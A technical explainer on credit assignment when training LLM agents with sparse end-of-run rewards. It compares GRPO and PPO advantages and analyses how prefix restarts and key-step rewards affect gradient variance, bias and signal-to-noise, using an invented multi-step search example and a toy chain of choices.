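# Credit assignment for long LLM agent runs with sparse rewards: prefix restarts, key-step rewards and gradient variance

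## Why one reward at the end teaches little about each step

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts at a task. A program or a second model scores each attempt, and an update to the weights makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more probable. Developers of large language models (LLMs) first used this method on single answers, such as a reply to a user or a solution to a mathematics problem. They now also use it on agents, which are LLMs that repeatedly write some reasoning, call a tool such as a search engine, and read the result. Most agent tasks yield a score only when the run is over. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which choices during the run earned that score.

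The example used throughout is a two-part search question from *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026): find the actor who starred with Glynn Turman in the film *J.D.'s Revenge*, then name the role that made this actor famous. The reference answer is Gunnery Sergeant Emil Foley. The run below is invented, but its mistake resembles one the paper reports from its own agent, which accepted the first plausible role without checking further.

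| Step | Thought and action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the film | A summary, with Turman in the lead |
| 2 | Search for the cast | A list of names |
| 3 | Search for reviews that name the main actors | Turman and Louis Gossett Jr. |
| 4 | Check which Gossett this is | A biography covering stage, film and television |
| 5 | Assume that Gossett's fame comes from television; search for television roles only | Fiddler, in *Roots* |
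| 6 | Search for Fiddler | A description of the character |
| 7 | Search for the date of the series | 1977 |
| 8 | Answer "Fiddler" | End of run, reward 0 |

One cycle of thought, action and observation is a *step*, and the complete run is a *trajectory*, written $\tau$. A step can be hundreds of tokens long, where tokens are the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. At step $i$, $a_i$ is the thought and action, $o_i$ is the observation that follows, and $s_i$ is the history so far, meaning the question and all earlier steps. The *policy* $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, which gives each possible $a_i$ a probability $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$. A *rollout* is a trajectory sampled from the policy for training. $H$ is the number of steps, here eight, which is also the limit Lyu and colleagues set in their experiments. The reward $R(\tau)$ is 1 for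 a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. This reward is *sparse* because it arrives only once for a long series of decisions.

Step 5 is the *first error step*, the earliest step that a judge considers a departure from a path to success. Steps 1 to 4 were sound, and steps 6 to 8 were reasonable given the result of step 5, but the reward of 0 doesn't distinguish them from the error.

### From one reward to a gradient

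Training looks for weights that maximise the expected reward

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}[R(\tau)]=\sum_\tau p_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $p_\theta(\tau)$ is the probability that the policy and the environment together produce $\tau$. This probability is a product,

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho(s_1)\prod_{i=1}^{H}\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\,P(o_i\mid s_i,a_i),$$

with $\rho(s_1)$ for the chance of drawing this question and $P$ for the environment's response to an action. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, get from here to the gradient quickly. The identity $\nabla_\theta p_\theta = p_\theta\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta$ turns the gradient of the sum into an average over trajectories, which rollouts can estimate. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the terms for $\rho$ and $P$ vanish because neither depends on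 $\theta$. That leaves the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[R(\tau)\sum_{i=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)\Big].$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the direction in weight space that makes $a_i$ more probable after the history $s_i$. The reward determines how far to move in that direction, and it is the same number for all eight steps. The search engine's text has no term of its own in the sum, so the trainer should compute the loss only on tokens that the policy wrote.

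The standard textbook improvement on this is to credit each action only with the reward that comes after it, since an action cannot affect earlier rewards. This doesn't help the search agent, because its only reward comes at the end, so the same reward comes after every step.

Subtracting a baseline helps more. Any number that does not depend on the action can come off the reward without changing the expected gradient: the probabilities of all possible actions add up to 1, and the gradient of a constant is zero. A good choice of baseline reduces the noise. The natural one is $V(s)$, the average reward that the policy earns from history $s$ onwards. If $Q(s,a)$ is the same average when the next action is $a$, the difference is the *advantage*,

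$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

For step 5, this is the chance of success just after the television-only search minus the chance just before it. Ideally, training would use that number for every step. GRPO and PPO, the two dominant algorithms in this field, are both designed to approximate it.

### GRPO: one number for the whole run

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, dates from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. It gets its baseline by running the same task several times. In the agent version that *ROSE* (2026) describes, a *group* consists of several environments in the same initial state. The agent works through each of them over many turns, and each finished trajectory gets one scalar reward. For $G$ rollouts with rewards $R_1,\dots,R_G$, the advantage of rollout $j$ is

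$$\hat A_j=\frac{R_j-\mu}{\sigma+\delta},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The small constant $\delta$, which *AgentMath* (2025) includes in its formula for tool-using runs, keeps the division stable. Every token in rollout $j$ then receives $\hat A_j$.

Suppose two of eight rollouts of the search question are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success gets a normalized reward of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Every token in the failed run in the table gets −0.58, so the four steps that correctly identified Gossett become slightly less probable along with the bad search.

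GRPO can still favor a correct step when the whole group is counted. Suppose six of the eight rollouts found Gossett, including both that succeeded. Over those six runs, the correct first half receives an advantage of +1.73 twice and −0.58 four times, a total of about +1.15. The two runs that settled on another actor get −0.58 each. The overall update therefore favors finding Gossett, but the useful signal is what remains after large opposing advantages have mostly cancelled. If all eight rollouts had found Gossett, the advantages would sum to zero but still leave noise, because each run words the step differently and the advantages would apply to somewhat different tokens. For a step that helps but isn't indispensable, such as the check in step 4, a group of eight can easily produce the wrong sign.

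Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, also criticize GRPO's baseline, which is estimated at the initial state and kept for the entire run. In the example, 0.25 is the chance of success when the question arrives. The chance is two in six after step 4 and close to zero after step 5, but GRPO still compares the reward with 0.25. Their method adds a step-level term to the GRPO advantage, for which the model rates each action again given the successful outcome. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the success rate rose from 77.6% under plain GRPO to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a simulated household, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated shop. Gains of that size suggest that coarse credit substantially lowers success rates, at least in environments like these.

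If all eight rollouts fail, the mean is 0 and every reward equals it, so every advantage is 0. The reward then contributes nothing to the gradient, however good some of the first halves were. The same happens when all eight succeed. Such a group is called a *uniform group*, and these groups are usual on hard tasks. The *pass rate* $p$ is the share of rollouts from a given starting point that succeed. Eight independent rollouts all fail with probability $(1-p)^8$, which is 10% for a pass rate of 0.25, 66% for 0.05 and 85% for 0.02.

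One response is to discard such groups. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps a group only if it contains at least one correct and one incorrect sample. Every group in the batch then provides a training signal, but generating the discarded rollouts still takes compute.

The spread of rewards within a group also gives early warning of a collapse in training. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RAGEN*, trained small agents on simple games with 16 rollouts per starting state. In Frozen Lake, where the agent crosses a slippery grid, the spread fell sharply at iteration 40 of a PPO run, but the average reward did not collapse until iteration 90. Dropping the quarter of the data with the least varied rewards delayed the collapse from iteration 100 to iteration 140, and dropping half prevented it. This filtering helped GRPO runs less.

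### PPO: a clipped update and a critic

Proximal Policy Optimization, or PPO, is the older algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, wanted to make several updates from one batch of rollouts without letting the policy drift too far from the one that produced them. Let $y_t$ be token $t$, let $s_t$ now be everything that precedes it, and let $\theta_{\text{old}}$ be the weights that generated the batch. The ratio

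$$r_t(\theta)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

is 1 before the first update and moves away from 1 as the token becomes more or less probable. PPO maximises

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_t\big[\min\big(r_t(\theta)\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t(\theta),1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\big].$$

The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the objective gives no further gain for raising the probability of a token with a positive advantage once it is 20% above its old value, or for lowering that of a token with a negative advantage once it is 20% below. On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues measured an average normalised score of 0.82 with this setting and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a substitute.

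GRPO uses the same ratio and the same clip. Its full objective is

$$J_{\text{GRPO}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1G\sum_{j=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|\tau_j|}\sum_{t=1}^{|\tau_j|}\min\big(r_{j,t}\hat A_j,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_{j,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_j\big)\Big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $|\tau_j|$ is the number of trained tokens in rollout $j$. The last term, with weight $\beta$, penalises distance from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and some versions leave it out. For credit assignment the difference that matters is in the advantage: GRPO has one $\hat A_j$ per run and PPO one $\hat A_t$ per token.

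PPO gets its token-level advantages from a *critic* $V_\phi$, a second model with weights $\phi$ that predicts future reward from the text so far. Let $u_t$ be the reward at token $t$, which is zero everywhere except at the end. The critic's surprise at each token is

$$\delta_t=u_t+\gamma V_\phi(s_{t+1})-V_\phi(s_t),$$

and the advantage is a weighted sum of the surprises from that point on:

$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

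The discount factor $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less when it is below 1, but trainers of language models commonly set it to 1. The parameter $\lambda$ controls how much the estimate relies on the critic, ranging from using the critic's next prediction at 0 to using the actual outcome at 1.

Suppose a perfect critic predicts a 0.25 chance of success when the question arrives, 0.33 after step 4 and 0.05 after step 5, and the final reward is 0. With $\lambda=0$ and $\gamma=1$, the advantages total +0.08 over steps 1 to 4, −0.28 over step 5 and −0.05 over steps 6 to 8. A careful human reader would assign blame in much the same way. With $\lambda=1$, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the current prediction. The first token of step 1 then gets −0.25 and the first token of step 5 gets −0.33, so the good opening steps are heavily blamed even though the critic is perfect.

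The advantage of PPO therefore depends on how accurate the critic is, and the critic has to learn from the same final rewards. *DeepSeekMath* drops the critic because it is usually another model about as large as the policy, and because a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. In *RAGEN*, the more stable method varied by game. PPO stayed stable longer than GRPO in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and in a gambling task. GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, and Wang and colleagues suspect that random slips on the ice make the value of a position hard to predict.

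### What agents add to the difficulty

Even in a single long answer, one reward covers thousands of tokens. Agents make more decisions, with greater consequences. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) estimates that a solution to a competition mathematics problem takes 10,000 to 30,000 tokens or more in a single turn. An agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, takes 20 to 100 turns or more and 100,000 to 500,000 tokens. Most of those turns are routine, and a few decide the outcome. Zhang also estimates that the signal per action is roughly a hundred times worse at a hundred turns, but this figure should not be relied on, because the survey later denies that any multiplier follows from length alone. The next section covers how noise depends on length.

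Tool outputs also make it harder to assign credit to individual steps. In a written proof, the model produces everything after the question and each line can be checked, whereas a search agent acts on text from elsewhere. A page may have changed since the last visit, a request may time out, and the recorded history may omit something that mattered, such as the state of a database. The same action can therefore succeed in one rollout and fail in another. Zhang points out that a choice that looks bad afterwards may have been the best one available given what the agent could see. Intermediate steps are also harder to check, because the value of a search query depends on what it returns.

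The third problem is the time rollouts take. *PEARL* (2026), a paper on training systems, reports that rollouts took 81.8% of the total running time when training an 8-billion-parameter model on SWE-bench, although they had four times as many GPUs as the weight updates. Rollouts also take much of the time in single-answer reasoning, but their share varies more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of about 70% to over 90% of the time per update, and adds new ones of 49% and 58%. A uniform group therefore wastes the most time-consuming part of training, and drawing more rollouts until a few succeed makes that part even longer.

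Zhang's survey of proposed remedies covers 69 papers from January 2024 to July 2026 and sorts them by the unit that receives credit (a token, a passage of reasoning, a turn, or one agent in a team) and by how the credit is determined. Some methods sample fresh continuations from the middle of a run and average their rewards. Others train a critic on whole turns, ask a language model to grade each step once the outcome is known, divide the reward using Shapley values from game theory, or measure how much a turn raised the estimated probability of success. GiGPO compares steps that different rollouts took from the same state (see the section on GRPO-style training). Zhang seems right to caution that a grade from a critic or a language model is only a proxy for a step's effect until someone checks it against real continuations from a restored state.

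### Two remedies for two different questions

This report concerns two remedies that Lyu and colleagues combine in a training method called SCoRe. When a small model (the student) fails a task, a larger model (the teacher) reads the run, finds the first wrong step and replaces it with a correction. The student then continues from there. A *prefix* is the part of a run before a chosen step. SCoRe treats the prefix before the error as a *verified prefix* because the teacher found no earlier error, and the student's success after the correction indirectly supports that judgment.

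The first remedy is the *prefix restart*. New rollouts begin at the end of the prefix instead of at the *full-task start*, the bare question the agent will face in deployment. For the search question, all eight rollouts would begin after step 4, with Gossett already identified. The policy writes the *continuation* from there, and the *remaining horizon* is four steps instead of eight. The group's mean reward now estimates the agent's chance of success from step 5. If the trainer also leaves the prefix tokens out of the loss, which is called *prefix masking*, steps 1 to 4 receive no blame.

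The second is the *key-step reward*, which the agent receives for making a better choice at the *key step*, in addition to any reward for the final answer. The key step is the point in a restarted rollout where the agent again makes the decision that went wrong before. Here, the agent must decide what to search for once it knows Gossett's name, and one better choice is to search across all of Gossett's notable roles.

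A prefix restart determines where a rollout begins, and a key-step reward determines what earns a reward. SCoRe uses both, but either can be used without the other, and they fail in different ways. If all eight continuations from step 5 end in a wrong answer, the restart alone produces another group with identical rewards. A key-step reward would still distinguish the rollouts that searched widely from those that repeated the television-only search. But if rollouts start from the beginning of the task, any that settle on the wrong actor never reach the decision that the key-step reward scores.

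The two methods also make different assumptions. The restart needs a prefix that is actually sound and an environment that can resume from it. The key-step reward requires knowing what the agent should have done at step 5, and a judge that recognises only the teacher's search would undervalue an equally good one worded differently.

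## What a restart does to the variance of the gradient

The usual case for prefix restarts is that shorter rollouts give a less noisy gradient. A trainer can only estimate the policy gradient from a limited number of rollouts, and a second batch from the same policy would give a different estimate. *Gradient variance* measures the spread of these estimates. If $g$ is the estimate from one rollout, a vector with one entry for each weight of the model, then

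$$\mathrm{Var}[g]=\mathbb{E}\|g-\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2=\mathbb{E}\|g\|^2-\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|^2,$$

which is the sum of the variances of all the entries. Lyu and colleagues prove an upper bound on this quantity that falls as the restart point moves later in the task, and they conclude that SCoRe's restarts reduce variance. The proof is sound, but an upper bound can fall while the variance beneath it rises. On hard tasks there is good reason to expect this. It need not be bad news, because the signal can grow faster than the noise.

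### The variance theorem

The theorem (number 4.3 in the paper) concerns REINFORCE, the basic estimator that multiplies each step's gradient direction by the reward that follows, with no critic and no clipping. Write $z_t=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ for the direction that makes step $t$ more probable, known as the *score*. Let $u_i$ be the reward at step $i$, and let $Y_t=\sum_{i=t}^{H}\gamma^{i-t}u_i$ be the discounted reward from step $t$ onwards. A rollout that starts at step $k$ gives the estimate

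$$g_k=\sum_{t=k}^{H}z_t\,Y_t .$$

The remaining horizon is $n=H-k+1$ steps. Lyu and colleagues assume that no reward exceeds $U$ in size, that no score is longer than $Z$, and that $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $C=U^2Z^2$, the theorem is

$$\mathrm{Var}[g_k]\le\frac{C}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(n-\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^{n})}{1-\gamma}\right)^2 .$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. At step $t$ there are $H-t+1$ rewards still to come, each at most $U$. Their discounts form a geometric series, so $|Y_t|\le U\,(1-\gamma^{H-t+1})/(1-\gamma)$.
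2. Multiplying by the score gives $\|z_tY_t\|\le ZU\,(1-\gamma^{H-t+1})/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. Counting steps from the end with $j=H-t+1$,
$$\|g_k\|\le\frac{ZU}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(1-\gamma^j)=\frac{ZU}{1-\gamma}\left(n-\frac{\gamma(1-\gamma^n)}{1-\gamma}\right).$$
4. The variance is at most $\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2$, because it equals that quantity minus a square. The limit on $\|g_k\|$ holds for every rollout, so its square is also a limit on $\mathbb{E}\|g_k\|^2$.

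Each step that the restart removes takes one positive term out of the sum, so the bound falls steadily as $k$ increases.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, its usual value in this field, the ratio $(1-\gamma^j)/(1-\gamma)$ approaches $j$. Summing $j$ from 1 to $n$ gives $n(n+1)/2$, so the bound becomes $C\,(n(n+1)/2)^2$. Restarting the eight-step search task after step 4 would cut the bound by a factor of about 13, from $1296C$ to $100C$.

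The remaining horizon is different from the *effective horizon* of reinforcement learning theory. That term often means $1/(1-\gamma)$, roughly how far ahead a discounted reward still counts, and a restart does not change this value. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the same term for a separate concept.

### How much of the reduction is real

Much of that thirteenfold reduction arises because the bound allows for the largest possible reward at every step. SCoRe gives each rollout a single reward, so $|Y_t|$ is at most $U$ regardless of how many steps remain. Step 3 of the proof then gives $\|g_k\|\le nZU$, and the variance bound becomes $Cn^2$. The restart lowers this bound from 64 units to 16, a fourfold reduction.

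Even this bound is loose, because the lengths of the scores add exactly only when all the scores point in the same direction. Scores at different steps are uncorrelated, because the average score $\mathbb{E}[z_t\mid s_t]$ is zero after any history. This is also why a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

For two steps $t<v$, the history $s_v$ contains step $t$, so it determines $z_t$, while $z_v$ has mean zero given $s_v$. Hence $\mathbb{E}[z_t\cdot z_v]=0$, the cross terms vanish, and $\mathbb{E}\|\sum_t z_t\|^2=\sum_t\mathbb{E}\|z_t\|^2\le nZ^2$. With one undiscounted reward $R$ for the whole rollout, $g=R\sum_t z_t$ and $R^2\le U^2$, so the variance is at most $Cn$.

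| Upper bound on the variance, in units of $C$ | 8 steps left | 4 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| SCoRe's theorem, discount near 1 | 1296 | 100 |
| One reward at the end | 64 | 16 |
| One reward at the end, uncorrelated scores | 8 | 4 |

The linear growth agrees with *The Optimal Token Baseline* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which describes noise building up over a long response like a random walk. The paper's measurements also show why the number of steps is a poor guide to the amount of noise. It estimates the *energy* of each response, the squared length of its summed scores, and finds that responses of equal length differ widely. Among responses to the same question, the longer ones tended to have less energy. Tokens the model writes with near certainty have scores close to zero, so a long routine passage may add little noise. If a restart skips four routine steps and keeps the uncertain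 ones, it may remove far less than half the energy.

The variance also depends on the scale of the loss. The GRPO objective in the previous section divides each rollout's contribution by its number of tokens. If every step has the same number of tokens, this divides $g$ by a multiple of $n$, and the tightest bound becomes proportional to $C/n$, which rises when the horizon shrinks from eight steps to four. The average gradient is divided by the same factor, so raw variance is a poor way to compare two kinds of rollout. The *signal-to-noise ratio*, $\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|/\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[g]}$, does not change when the whole gradient is rescaled.

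Lyu and colleagues also state that their conclusion can extend to GRPO's clipped objective, but their proof covers only the simple estimator.

### A case where the restart adds noise

In a small example, an agent makes $n$ choices in a row and earns a reward of 1 only if all of them are right. Each choice is right with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, where all the choices share the parameter $\theta$. Training is at $\theta=0$, so $p=0.5$. A restart begins after the earlier choices have been made correctly, so $n$ counts only the choices that remain.

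The score of a right choice is $1-p=0.5$, and that of a wrong choice is $-p=-0.5$. REINFORCE without a baseline multiplies the sum of the scores by the reward. The result is zero unless every choice is right, and then the sum is $n/2$. Writing $q=2^{-n}$ for the pass rate, $g$ equals $n/2$ with probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, which gives

$$\mathbb{E}[g]=\frac{n}{2}\,q,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[g]=\Big(\frac n2\Big)^2q(1-q),\qquad \frac{\mathbb{E}[g]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[g]}}=\sqrt{\frac{q}{1-q}} .$$

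A group of eight rollouts has mixed results unless all succeed or all fail, so its probability of being mixed is $1-q^8-(1-q)^8$.

| Choices left | Pass rate | Average gradient | Gradient variance | Signal-to-noise ratio | Chance of a mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 0.016 | 0.062 | 0.063 | 3% |
| 4 | 6.3% | 0.125 | 0.234 | 0.258 | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.577 | 90% |
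| 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.063 | 1 | 99% |

Going from eight choices to four raises the variance from 0.062 to 0.234, nearly four times as large, while SCoRe's upper bound falls from 324 to 25. All three upper bounds hold in both cases, with $U=1$ and $Z=0.5$, so $C=0.25$. The restart is still a large improvement, because it makes the average gradient eight times as large and the signal-to-noise ratio about four times as large. Averaging over $N$ independent rollouts multiplies this ratio by $\sqrt N$, so reaching a ratio of 1 would take 255 full rollouts (2,040 choices) but only 15 restarted rollouts (60 choices).

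The gradient variance rises because the variance of the reward, $q(1-q)$, grows about fifteenfold, from 0.0039 to 0.0586, while the length factor, $(n/2)^2$, falls only fourfold, from 16 to 4. Full rollouts in this example have low gradient variance only because nearly all of them earn zero reward and so add nothing to the gradient.

Even with a baseline, shortening the chain can still increase the gradient's variance. When the baseline is the true pass rate, the variance is 0.062 for eight choices, 0.207 for four, 0.094 for two and 0 for one. The shortest chains have much lower variance than they did without a baseline, but going from eight choices to four still adds noise.

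Restarts do lower the variance when the agent already gets most choices right. If each choice is right with probability 0.9, the pass rate is 43% with eight choices left and 66% with four. The sum of the scores after a success is $0.1n$, where $n$ is the number of choices left, so the variance without a baseline falls from 0.157 to 0.036. The theorem is accurate in this case, but a restart is less necessary because about 99% of groups of eight full rollouts would already include both successes and failures.

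### Reward variance supplies the signal

*Reward variance*, which is easy to confuse with gradient variance, is the spread of rewards among rollouts from the same starting point. For rewards of 0 and 1 it is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the pass rate from that point. A trainer wants low gradient variance relative to the average gradient, but needs some reward variance because the average gradient is zero without it.

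To see why, take the mean reward $V$ as a baseline, so that the expected gradient equals $\mathbb{E}[(R-V)\sum_t z_t]$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$\|\mathbb{E}[g]\|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[R]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_t z_t\Big\|^2}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[R]}\;Z\sqrt n .$$

If every rollout from a prefix earns nearly the same reward, the expected gradient from that prefix is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) establishes a result of this kind for language models and extends it to PPO. It also shows that optimizers such as Adam do not solve the problem, because they rescale the gradient of the whole batch, and such a starting point still contributes almost nothing compared with the others.

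*Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives the gradient variance for a single question under Dr. GRPO and RLOO, two relatives of GRPO, after projecting the gradient to a single number. According to the summary of that analysis in *Optimizing What Policies Learn From* (2026), the question-dependent part of the variance is also governed by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate, provided that rollouts are independent and rewards are suitably uncorrelated with the projected scores. If a restart raises the pass rate from 0.02 to 0.5, $p(1-p)$ rises from about 0.02 to 0.25. If the scores stayed the same size, this alone would make the variance almost thirteen times as large. The increase would be a sign that the restart had worked, because it would come from the higher pass rate.

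Plain GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group, so the effect of a restart appears in the share of groups that are mixed. The squared advantages average almost exactly 1 in a mixed group and are all 0 in a uniform one, so their average over many groups is almost exactly this share. In the chain of choices, the share rises from 3% to 40% when the restart cuts eight choices to four. More rollouts then contribute to the gradient, and each adds both signal and noise.

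A restart point is therefore useful only if some continuations from it succeed and others fail. If the prefix leaves only a trivial last step, nearly all continuations succeed and the rewards in the group are again nearly identical, even though the horizon is as short as possible.

### What a fixed prefix removes, and what a batch puts back

The *law of total variance* separates the effects of a restart. Let $h$ be the prefix of a full rollout, and let $g$ now include only the scores of the steps after it. Then

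$$\mathrm{Var}[g]=\mathbb{E}_h\big[\mathrm{Var}[g\mid h]\big]+\mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathbb{E}[g\mid h]\big).$$

The average of $\mathrm{Var}[g\mid h]$ is the noise among continuations of the same prefix. The other term is the spread between prefixes, which arises because some are more likely to succeed than others. Fixing one prefix $h^*$ removes this spread and leaves $\mathrm{Var}[g\mid h^*]$, which can be larger than the average of $\mathrm{Var}[g\mid h]$ over all prefixes.

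In the chain of eight choices, a restart raises the variance of the gradient from 0.062 to 0.234. Prefix masking alone, which leaves out the first four scores, reduces the variance from 0.062 to 0.0156, of which 0.0146 is noise within prefixes and 0.0009 is spread between them. Fixing the prefix removes the 0.0009. But the restart uses the one prefix in sixteen from which success is possible, and the other fifteen contribute no variance. The variance within the chosen prefix is therefore sixteen times the average of 0.0146, which is the 0.234 in the table.

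Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) applied a finer version of this decomposition to simulated robots in *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. They separated the variance due to visiting a limited number of states, sampling one action in each state, and following one path afterwards. On a simulated humanoid, the part due to states was small. With plain discounted rewards and a good state-dependent baseline, the paths after the action contributed much more than the action itself. If language agents behaved similarly, fixing the starting state would by itself remove little noise, and most of the benefit would have to come from shorter or better continuations. The comparison is distant, however, because the robot receives rewards throughout its movement. Tucker and colleagues also expect the action term to matter more where one action can ruin the outcome,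 and a first error step is such an action.

Real training also uses many prefixes, which brings the spread between them back. Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, give the formula for questions, and it carries over directly to prefixes. Suppose a batch of $B$ rollouts consists of $M$ prefixes drawn at random from a pool, with $G$ rollouts from each. Let $\Sigma_w$ be the average covariance within a prefix and $\Sigma_b$ the covariance of the average gradients of different prefixes. The average of $G$ rollouts from one random prefix has covariance $\Sigma_b+\Sigma_w/G$. Averaging over $M=B/G$ independent prefixes gives

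$$\mathrm{Cov}[\hat g]=\frac{1}{B}\Sigma_w+\frac{G}{B}\Sigma_b .$$

For a fixed number of rollouts, larger groups leave fewer prefixes and make the $\Sigma_b$ term larger. With 64 rollouts, this term is eight times as large when eight rollouts start from each of eight prefixes as when one starts from each of 64. Choi and colleagues tested this prediction on a 7-billion-parameter model, with questions in place of prefixes. They computed baselines from separate rollouts so that both allocations had equally good baselines. Eight rollouts per question consistently gave a higher gradient variance than one, and the gap was wider when the questions came from several domains instead of mathematics alone.

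GRPO can't use one rollout per prefix, because it needs a group of rollouts from the same prefix to compute its baseline. But the formula is still a reason not to build a batch from a few carefully verified prefixes. A batch built from a single prefix would have no variation between prefixes, and would precisely estimate only how to continue from that one history.

### A restart changes the gradient itself

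So far the comparison has been between noise levels, but full and restarted rollouts also have different averages. Let $P_\theta(h)$ be the probability that the agent produces prefix $h$ from the full-task start, and let $V_\theta(h)$ be its pass rate from there. The objective is $J=\sum_h P_\theta(h)V_\theta(h)$, and the product rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_h V_\theta(h)\,\nabla_\theta P_\theta(h)+\sum_h P_\theta(h)\,\nabla_\theta V_\theta(h).$$

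The terms with $\nabla_\theta P_\theta$ make good prefixes more probable, and the terms with $\nabla_\theta V_\theta$ improve the continuations, weighted by how often the agent reaches each prefix. If we train only from a restart at $h^*$ with the prefix masked, we estimate only $\nabla_\theta V_\theta(h^*)$. The search agent would practise finding the role that made Gossett famous, but its reward would no longer depend on whether it could find Gossett. Steps 1 to 4 could improve only through weights they share with the later steps.

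The restarted estimate of the full-task gradient is biased. In the chain of eight choices, the full-task gradient is 0.0156, and each half of the chain contributes 0.0078. The restart gives 0.125, sixteen times the contribution of the second half, because the agent would reach this prefix on its own only once in sixteen attempts.

Weighting can correct this. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the general rule. If the trainer samples states from a distribution $\mu$ instead of the distribution $d^\pi$ that the policy visits, it must multiply each contribution by $d^\pi(s)/\mu(s)$, and $\mu$ must cover every state that the policy visits. In the chain, the restarted half gets a weight of 1/16, which lowers the average to the correct 0.0078 and the variance to 0.0009. That variance is a seventeenth of the 0.0156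 that full rollouts give for the same half, and each restarted rollout is only half as long.

The correction is rarely practical, because nobody knows how often a language agent would arrive at a given history or an equivalent one. Wang and colleagues leave it out of their working algorithm and describe the result as biased. Their algorithm restarts from stored prefixes in proportion to an estimate of how uncertain their outcomes are. On hard tasks, the exact correction would also undo much of the restart's benefit, because a prefix that the agent almost never reaches unaided would get a weight close to zero. A trainer who omits the weight deliberately gives the agent more practice on a rare situation than the full task would, in the hope that the situation will become common.

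A baseline makes no such change. Li and colleagues' method, the Optimal Token Baseline, is a good example because it goes further than GRPO's group mean and still leaves the target alone. For each token position $t$, it subtracts a weighted average of the rewards in the group,

$$\hat B_t=\frac{\sum_j R_j\,W_{j,t}}{\sum_j W_{j,t}},$$

where $W_{j,t}$ is the energy that rollout $j$ has accumulated up to that position. The exact energy would require a separate backward pass for every token. Li and colleagues approximate each token's share by $1-2\pi(y_t)+\sum_v\pi(v)^2$, where $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability of the chosen token and the sum runs over the vocabulary. This is close to 0 for a token that the model was sure of, and 0.5 for a choice between two equally likely tokens.

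Suppose a successful rollout has energy 1 at some position and a failed one has energy 3. The ordinary mean reward is 0.5, and the weighted mean is 0.25. Using the weighted mean as the baseline shrinks the failed rollout's advantage from −0.5 to −0.25 and raises the successful one's from 0.5 to 0.75, so the noisier rollout gets the smaller multiplier. The ideal baseline depends only on the position and on averages over the policy, not on the token being credited, so it doesn't change the expected gradient. Estimating it from a group of $N$ rollouts adds a small bias that shrinks in proportion to $1/N$.

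On mathematics problems that allow up to five rounds of Python, a 7-billion-parameter model reached a peak score of 28.1 on the AIME 2025 competition with this baseline and 18.5 with GRPO. Groups of four performed about as well as groups of 32 and used about two-thirds fewer tokens. These training results support the method better than the proof of optimality does, because the proof assumes that scores at different positions tend to point the same way. The identity $\mathbb{E}[z_t\cdot z_v]=0$, which follows from a fact used in the same paper, rules this out on average.

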